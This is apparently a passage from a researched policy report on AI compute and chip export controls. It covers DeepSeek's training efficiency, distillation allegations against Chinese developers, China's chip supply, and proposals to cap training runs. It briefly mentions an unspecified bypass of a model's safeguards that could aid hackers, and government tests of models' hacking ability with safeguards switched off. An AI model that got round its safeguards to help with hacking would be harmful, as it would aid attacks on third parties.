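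DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers need more rounding, and the errors build up in long sums. In one test on the H800, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. To limit these errors, the engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale and moved partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 steps. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

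### V4 and the shortage of computing power

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. The operation counts below use the same formula as for V3 and cover only the main training.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
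| Training operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

In DeepSeek's own tests, the basic version of V4-Flash beat the basic version of V3.2, an improved V3, on most benchmarks. By this count, V4-Flash took a quarter less computing to train than the original V3, and it uses about a third as many weights per token.

The computing power used for DeepSeek's largest training run grew only threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that would mean more than eightfold growth over the same period. DeepSeek therefore fell further behind in computing power while its algorithms improved.

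ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays reports from the Chinese news site 36Kr that a serious training failure in mid-2025, internal disagreements and the move from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips delayed V4. DeepSeek also put off training the model to generate images because the company lacked computing power and cash. ChinaTalk concludes that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". When V4 came out, DeepSeek said that supply would be tight until Huawei shipped enough Ascend 950 systems, and that V4-Pro could then become much cheaper, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. In July, DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) reported that DeepSeek would double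 its developer prices at peak hours. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

DeepSeek's next savings were in memory, where Chinese hardware is weakest. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, stores about 890 bytes for each earlier token, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026). At that rate, a million tokens would fit in less than one gigabyte, compared with about 70 gigabytes for V3. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, so this helps a company that depends on Huawei's Ascend chips more than one that can buy Nvidia's newest chips.

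Training on Ascend remains the harder test. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports the use of Huawei chips to refine a DeepSeek model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. 虎嗅网 cites a report that DeepSeek plans to begin the main training of its next frontier model on Ascend 950DTs as early as the end of 2026. The outlet doesn't expect the full results before 2028.

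### Did Chinese developers train on Blackwell chips?

Some of DeepSeek's apparent algorithmic progress may come from undeclared hardware. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, and Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the report. Two months later a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, but did not explain how the US government knew.

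In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the accusation beyond DeepSeek. He posted that his research had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwells, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Singh does not report DePue's evidence.

None of these claims comes with proof that outsiders can check. Not all of them imply smuggling, because before November 2026 a Chinese company could often lawfully rent Blackwells abroad. ChinaTalk says other Chinese developers relied on smuggled chips and foreign rentals while DeepSeek took on the burden of making Chinese chips work. If DePue is right, DeepSeek's record is weaker evidence of what algorithms can do without good chips, but its published designs would still reduce the computing needed on any hardware.

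### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach the same result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b rises as algorithms improve. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed to get the same result fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

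The estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. A second method, which follows the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, gives 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Barnett cites published estimates from 3 to 60. A factor between 3 and 10 seems reasonable for rough calculations, but the data don't rule out a value well outside that range.

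Some of this progress comes from large individual advances rather than a steady flow of small improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the Transformer. It also finds that the gains depend heavily on the scale of training. An earlier estimate put the total saving over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for very small training runs it could be only about 20-fold.

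### How long a smaller developer takes to catch up

Suppose a developer has a tenth of the computing power that a leader used for a particular model. It can match that model once algorithms have become ten times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is:

ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

| Developer's share of the leader's compute | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
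| One third | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |

One tenth is a realistic case because V4-Pro's main training took about 10²⁵ operations, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶.

The wait is shorter if the smaller developer also gets more chips. If two developers use the same algorithms and both increase their computing power fivefold a year, the one with a tenth of the other's computing power trails by about ten months when g is 3 and eight months when g is 6. Chip controls lengthen the lag by slowing the growth of the smaller developer's computing power.

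However, these figures are for matching a fixed result, such as the ability to design a certain weapon. In a race to build the best model, the leader gains from the same progress. An American company can read DeepSeek's papers, adopt the useful ideas and run them on ten times as many chips. It may even gain more from them than DeepSeek does, since some improvements work better at larger scale. This effect would be smaller than in the study above, which covered a much wider range of scales than a tenfold difference between two large training runs.

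Finding better algorithms also takes chips. DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens for each. The larger was about the size of its earlier V2, which uses 21 billion weights per token, so one run took roughly 4 per cent of the computing used to train V3. Comparing 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic required two such runs. Many ideas fail, and a dozen comparisons like that would take about as much computing as training V3.

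Serving users can take more computing than training. Reading or writing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so serving V4-Pro would take as much computing as its main training after about 99 trillion tokens. ByteDance said in December 2025 that its Doubao models were handling more than 50 trillion tokens a day. At that volume, V4-Pro would reach 99 trillion in two days, although reusing stored text would reduce the computing needed.

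### Distillation: learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one instead of discovering everything itself. With full access to the stronger model, the developer can train its own to copy the probabilities the stronger model assigns to each possible next token. DeepSeek does this legitimately with its own models. It trained specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in V4.

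A customer of a closed American model usually gets only its text, but can still collect millions of answers, some with detailed reasoning. Training a new model on these answers, known as distillation, gives a developer with few chips some of the benefit of the computing and research that the American company has already paid for.

American developers usually forbid customers to train competing models this way. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, and that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to get around access limits. Anthropic then accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The last column assumes 5,000 tokens per exchange.

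| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 65 billion |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 17 billion |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 0.75 billion |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other businesses. It did not publish the records. Critics replied that American developers had also trained on other people's books and websites without asking, and Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't contradict the accusation.

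Distillation from Claude seems to have contributed little to DeepSeek's general ability. On this assumption, 0.75 billion tokens is about 0.002 per cent of V4-Pro's main training data. But well-chosen examples of reasoning are far more useful than ordinary web pages, and 65 billion tokens would be a very large dataset for the final stage of training. DeepSeek may also have obtained answers from other models or through accounts that Anthropic didn't find.

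Distillation can shorten a lag but can't easily eliminate it, because somebody has to build the stronger model first. The copying company still needs chips to train on that model's answers and serve its own users. Anthropic used the case to argue for stricter chip controls. Detecting suspicious accounts is a more direct response, though a company that blocks them aggressively will also turn away honest customers.

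### The measured lag

Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, used a capabilities index based on the method of Ho and colleagues to estimate in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the frontier by about three months on average. The open-weight group included models from Meta, an American company, which may explain part of the difference.

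DeepSeek estimates that V4 is three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were four or five months old, but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap felt larger to ChinaTalk. Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on similar tasks, and the comparison leaves out models that American companies have built but not released.

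The gap also varies by task. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability against the leading closed models, with results that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws it used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
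| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap between those models and Kimi K3. Even so, Kimi K3 was much further behind on the hardest task than on the others. It also completed one full attack on the simulated network, which matters more than its rank if the concern is what people can do with a downloaded copy.

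A lag of three to seven months is shorter than the eight to ten months calculated above for a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power. Copied answers, hidden chips, faster algorithmic progress or benchmarks that overstate smaller models' abilities could each explain the difference. The estimates are too rough to separate these causes.

### The licence requirement for Mythos and Fable

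Washington has also tried to control who may use a model. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, the version for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions and was meant for specialised users. It was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule, and was issued under the 2018 export-control law and the Export Administration Regulations. The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

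The immediate cause, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, was an Amazon researcher's report of a way around Fable's safeguards that might help hackers. Amazon's chief executive had passed the report on. Anthropic replied that the same technique worked on models that had been on sale for months. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a separate report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

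On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement so that they could use Mythos. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* says that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

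It is legally unsettled what, if anything, is exported when a foreign customer uses Fable. Export rules suit files sent abroad, but a customer who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay in an American data centre. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the act of answering or the model's ability. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States had not generally treated foreign use of American software services as an export. BIS took a similar view of rented chips until it changed its position.

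A targeted restriction could make distillation harder by keeping suspicious customers away from the newest models. The June letter was far too broad for that, because it cut off allies as well as rivals. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

It also did not affect models that were already available for download. Moonshot released Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable returned and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July, which gave businesses that feared another American shutdown an obvious alternative.

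Beijing can restrict that alternative too. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese export controls now apply to models with more than 2 trillion weights, which affects the distribution of Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud but leaves the 1.6-trillion V4-Pro below the limit. According to Singh, a source at a Chinese developer feared that American lawmakers could make it illegal to download and use Chinese models. Chinese companies would then lose customers in the United States, but some of their scarce chips would be freed for users at home.

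## How much computing power China has, and what the controls have changed

Chinese companies get AI computing power by buying foreign chips lawfully, buying smuggled ones, renting chips abroad, or using chips designed in China. Nobody publishes a full count by route, so researchers add up estimates of very uneven quality. Their central figures suggest that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s in early 2026, and 4.6 million or more by late that year.

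### The four routes on one scale

To add up different chips, researchers usually convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This measure suits training better than inference, and it undervalues the H20 in particular. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?* (Zakaria, April 2026) covers all four routes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling and compares it with the other chips inside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, in Russian, reports a later estimate and a 2027 forecast by the Institute for Progress. The brackets below contain 90 per cent ranges. Some of the figures for Epoch AI and the institute are calculated from the shares they gave.

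| Route | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Zakaria, April 2026 | Institute for Progress, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully | 1.2 million, including Chinese-made | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | 2.7 million, including Chinese-made |
| Chinese-made | Included above | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | Included above |
| Smuggled | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.35 million) | About 900,000 |
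| Rented abroad | Not counted | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | 1 million |
| Total | 1.9 million | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 4.6 million |

The figure for lawful purchases is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. For Chinese chips, Zakaria relied on company reports and Epoch AI's data, and the main doubt is whether the chips perform as advertised. For rented chips, he started from known clusters, mainly one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and scaled up to allow for undiscovered clusters. Another analyst's estimate of the rented amount, in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, ranges from 670,000 to 9 million.

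Singh reports that the Institute for Progress expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. It forecast a total of 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with 2.8 million of them rented remotely. The forecast came before the November rule on remote access, so the rented part may turn out much smaller.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, written after the rule came out, estimates that China rents about a fifth of its computing power. It puts the rented clusters at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of around 6 million.

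Zakaria counts 1.8 million chips inside China and the institute counts 3.6 million, but this doesn't mean that China's supply doubled within a year. The production and deliveries described in earlier sections explain only about half of the increase: some 390,000 chips from Huawei, perhaps 80,000 H200s, and 480,000 smuggled chips if smuggling continued at the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025. Smaller Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia's weaker graphics cards could account for some of the rest, and differences in the two counts' assumptions probably account for a good deal of it.

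Chinese officials publish their own figure for the country's computing power, in exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured at 16 bits, and 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026) gives 2,592 for the end of September 2026. If both figures use the same measure, they equal the computing power of about 800,000 and 2.6 million H100s. The second is well below the institute's 3.6 million for chips inside China, but it is consistent with Zakaria's count plus the additions listed above.

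### Three estimates of smuggling

Smuggling has the widest range relative to its size, and the three main estimates are less independent than they look.

| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | |
| Zakaria | Uses the figure above | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

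The CNAS (2025) study by Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might handle. Zakaria took its median of 140,000 chips and counted each one as an H100, although the study assumed that about a third were slower A100s. Under that assumption, his total of 452,000 is about 37,000 too high, which is small compared with the width of the range.

Epoch AI used the same seller method for half of its estimate and got about 700,000. For the other half, it added up alleged cases of diversion, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the smuggling that occurs, and got about 530,000.

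Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nine-tenths of the listed chips. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 processors the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies sending any to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none arrived there.

### Where the counts overlap

The missing Megaspeed chips could easily appear in a total twice. If they are in an undisclosed data centre in Malaysia, one researcher may count them as smuggled and another as rented. Researchers estimating smuggling also have to avoid counting a chip once when it leaves Supermicro and again when a dealer sells it in Shenzhen. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging the two parts of its estimate instead of adding them.

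The label "Chinese-made" is also misleading. Zakaria counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together need 1.9 million dies. Outside estimates of how many dies Huawei got from TSMC start at 2 million, so TSMC could have made the silicon for nearly all of those Ascends. They account for more than three-quarters of the computing power in this row. The row shows what Chinese companies have, but it is a poor guide to how much SMIC can make.

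The published shares are also calculated from different totals. Epoch AI says smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, not counting rented chips. The institute's estimate of a fifth, reported in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, counts them. Without rentals, 900,000 is a quarter of the institute's total, so the two estimates are closer than they seem.

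In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino tried to check his colleague Zakaria's total by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. He calculated that serving all their users keeps about 237,000 H100s busy. After allowing for idle time and adding 128,000 for training, he got a minimum of 558,000 H100s. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, which raised his estimate to 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's.

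The agreement is weak evidence because the last step multiplies everything by five, on the assumption that 20 per cent of chips work. If 30 per cent work, the estimate is 1.9 million, and if 10 per cent work, it is 5.6 million. Corvino himself says both men could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### Compared with the United States and single companies

Epoch AI estimates that the world's leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table compares China's share with some of the largest American holdings.

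| Owner or user | H100-equivalents, around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | About 14 million |
| All Chinese companies, including rentals | 2.8 million |
| All Chinese companies, excluding rentals | 1.8 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | About 1.2 million |
| Musk's xAI | About 660,000 |

OpenAI alone could use about as much computing power as all the chips in China provided. The rows overlap, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent from the big five, and ByteDance uses some of Oracle's chips in Johor. The Johor chips can be counted as American, by owner, or as Chinese, by user, but counting them as both makes the combined total too large.

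The American companies' computing power has also been growing faster than the rest of the world's. The big five owned 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, or about fourfold a year. China's official figure grew more slowly, by 146 per cent (about 2.5-fold) in the year to September 2026.

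Published ratios between the two countries vary from five to about a hundred because they measure different things:

- **Installed computing power:** *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a ratio of five.
- **Computing power for training:** the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at about sixteen.
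- **New chips in 2026:** the institute expects Huawei to make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents against 6.89 million for the United States, according to Feith, a ratio of 43 to 111.

People often quote the ratio of sixteen as if it applied to all AI computing power, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* does. That can't be right if China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, because sixteen times that number would be nearly four times the world's stock at the end of 2025.

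### What China would have bought without the controls

Nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, so a large gap doesn't show how much of it the controls caused.

The main rival explanation is that Chinese companies have less money to spend. Kyle Chan, who testified before the House committee on China in April 2026, attributed the industry's constraints to limited capital as well as limited computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the five big American companies would spend $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. This 7.5-fold gap in spending is larger than the fivefold gap in installed chips. On these figures alone, one could argue that lower spending explains China's shortfall in computing power.

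But spending depends on the controls too, because a company that can't get chips has less reason to build data centres. Prices are better evidence. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they were only short of money. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $34 billion. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

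Chinese policy further complicates the comparison. Beijing has caused part of the present shortage itself, because since 2025 it has kept out chips that Washington would allow. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that the state allocates some chips to companies inefficiently. That may explain how Corvino can assume that most chips are idle while developers complain of a shortage, since the idle chips may be in provincial government clusters that those developers can't use.

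The effect of the controls also depends on which ones are counted. If the United States had imposed all of them except the 2022 chip rule, Chinese companies would have bought many more Nvidia chips and fewer Ascends. Without any controls since 2019, Huawei would still be ordering from TSMC, probably on much finer processes than SMIC's, and might be selling far better chips than it does now.

ChinaTalk makes a narrower estimate of how long the November 2026 rule alone will delay China in reaching a given amount of computing power in large clusters. Each 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The delay would therefore reach the six months in the article's title only if the rule stopped somewhat more than half of the rented computing power.

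About half the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty over how much the rule will stop. The exemption for recommender systems could matter a great deal, because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance.

### From fewer chips to weaker models

Critics of the controls point to how close Chinese models are to American ones. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. There is no comparable series from before the controls began in October 2022, so nobody can say whether they changed the lag.

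A small lag is compatible with a large gap in computing power, because the lag grows only with the logarithm of the gap. Take the model in the previous section, in which both sides increase their computing power fivefold a year and algorithms become g times as efficient. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power then trails by this many years:

ln(16) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(5))

If g is 6, the lag is about ten months. Halving the smaller developer's computing power again would add only two and a half months. Controls could therefore halve the number of chips Chinese developers have and still change the lag by an amount that is hard to distinguish from its normal variation.

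The Institute for Progress attempted its own counterfactual for models. By its calculation, which Heffernan relays, a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lag of about 13 months. The institute measured 6.5, and attributed the difference to distillation from American models. How much there is to explain depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (g) | Expected lag (months) | Left to explain (months) |
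|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 8.7 | 2.2 |

The institute's answer is close to the top row. If progress is faster, there is less for distillation to explain, and hidden chips and benchmark scores that overstate ability account for part of what remains. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models are a very efficient way to start training a model to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress.

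DeepSeek's V3 is a poor test of the current controls, because the company trained it on H800s, which the 2022 rule let Nvidia sell. Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that there was "some merit" in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI. But he rejected the claim that advanced models don't need large numbers of advanced chips.

The shortage shows more clearly when companies run their models. In July 2025 Moonshot apologised to users because Kimi K2 was slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar problems, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Publishing a model's weights is partly a way around the shortage, since companies abroad with more chips can then run the model for users.

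After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive said the company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. Lau's statement is more believable because investors wouldn't want to hear it. Still, executives have reasons to blame Washington for delays, and American developers such as Anthropic cite such shortages when they ask for tighter controls.

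The controls do little to limit some uses of AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on China, argues that Chinese factories can improve AI by using it and collecting the resulting data. Efficient open-weight models reduce the number of chips this takes. A country whose best models are seven months behind the frontier could still get more economic value from older models than the leading country gets from AI.

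### Nvidia's lost market share

Nvidia dominated the Chinese market until recently. Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. By August 2026 Nvidia and AMD were "virtually locked out", according to *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (The Business Times, 2026).

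Chinese suppliers have taken over much of the domestic market. Morgan Stanley estimates that China met 42 per cent of its own demand for AI chips in 2025 and will meet 70 per cent by 2030. In a June 2026 survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese technology executives said they spent 30 per cent of their accelerator budgets on local chips and expected to spend 46 per cent over the next year.

That survey also implies that 70 per cent of the money still went to foreign chips, although Nvidia could hardly sell in China at the time. Smuggling and purchases for data centres abroad probably explain much of this. The Institute for Progress expected chips designed in the United States to provide about 65 per cent of China's computing power in 2027. Nvidia has therefore lost most of its lawful sales in mainland China, but Chinese developers still depend on its chips.

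Chinese suppliers can take a large share of the market while China is still short of chips. Their growth would contradict the evidence of a shortage only if they could make enough chips to end it. For now, Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, and only a fifth of CXMT's new HBM3 memory is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

Nvidia's lost share in China is a failure for anyone who wanted the country to keep buying American chips. It is a drawback for those who wanted to keep computing power scarce there, and a serious one if the revenue Nvidia lost helps Huawei and CXMT solve their production problems. These two aims conflicted from the start. Beijing also refused the H20 and H200, so the controls are not solely responsible for Nvidia's lost share or for any scarcity of computing power in China.

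### Military use

Military use was the main justification given for the 2022 rule, but there is less evidence about it than about any other outcome. Corvino says military AI leaves "essentially no public trace". He allows 45,000 H100-equivalents for government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems together, and calls this the number he trusts least.

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found procurement records showing that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Some buyers had ties to defence and intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The Jamestown Foundation has described Chinese research on distilling models for military use.

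These quantities are negligible compared with 660,000 smuggled chips, but they could still be useful to the military. If one copy of a large model needs eight chips, 56 chips can run seven copies, which may be enough for a team that analyses satellite images or plans operations. The state can also give the armed forces priority for scarce chips and leave Tencent and Moonshot short, so a national total is a poor measure of what the military lacks.

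The controls may still hold back the Chinese military indirectly. If its engineers adapt civilian models, as the research on distillation suggests, a delay at DeepSeek or Alibaba eventually delays them too. They can also download any open-weight model, including American ones, on the day of its release, and outsiders can't tell from chip counts what they do with it.

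## Using control of the chip supply to restrain AI development

Export controls can limit China's computing power even if nobody knows what its chips are used for. Some researchers want to use the same concentrated chip supply to slow AI development everywhere, or to check that rival countries are keeping an agreement about it. For either purpose, governments would need to know where the chips are and roughly what each large cluster is used for.

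### The argument of *The Closing Window*

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. He doesn't ask governments to stop AI development now, only to keep the ability to do so. His argument runs as follows:

1. Governments may later decide that further frontier development is too dangerous, even if they don't think so today.
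2. At present they could stop it by limiting training, because that takes many chips and the supply is concentrated.
3. They would have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy of a model survives, and a copy can run on a few chips.
4. Several trends are making a limit on training harder to enforce, and governments can't reverse some of them.
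5. Nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, so governments should take precautions early.

Governments can't reliably find and delete a dangerous model, so they would have to restrict models whose abilities nobody has measured yet, rather than wait for evidence of danger.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI development. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. He considers another six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips, and the other four reversible, such as states refusing inspections. These are his own judgements, and he gives no date for losing the option.

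The case for acting early depends on how burdensome the precautions are. Barnett wants governments to trace existing chips, make developers report what their models can do, fund research on monitoring, and exchange information with China. These measures would impose a fairly small burden. He also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offering them remote access instead, which would keep chips in large, visible data centres but make small companies dependent on big cloud providers.

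### A limit of 10²⁴ operations

Barnett bases his regime on a draft treaty he co-wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. People could still use existing models.

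These limits are low. DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, was trained with 3.3 times the maximum amount of computing. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, about 320 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, while 16 would take almost five years. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit less effective each year.

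They admit that the treaty would give up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, and that governments don't currently want it. They also doubt that the United States could achieve much alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause that other countries ignored would probably gain a couple of years.

### Old chips, better algorithms and scattered training

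Large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, but a small number that nobody can find could make a treaty fail. The 320 H100s needed to break the limit in 90 days are equal to 0.05 per cent of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimated smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, or refuse to reveal those in military data centres.

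Better algorithms make each hidden chip more useful. Suppose someone runs 16 H100s for a year, which gives about 2 × 10²³ operations. To match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, algorithms would have to become about 500 times as efficient:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 |

The real wait is probably longer, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found much smaller gains for small training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the limit whenever a new model needs less computing to match an older one. But each reduction brings more laboratories under inspection.

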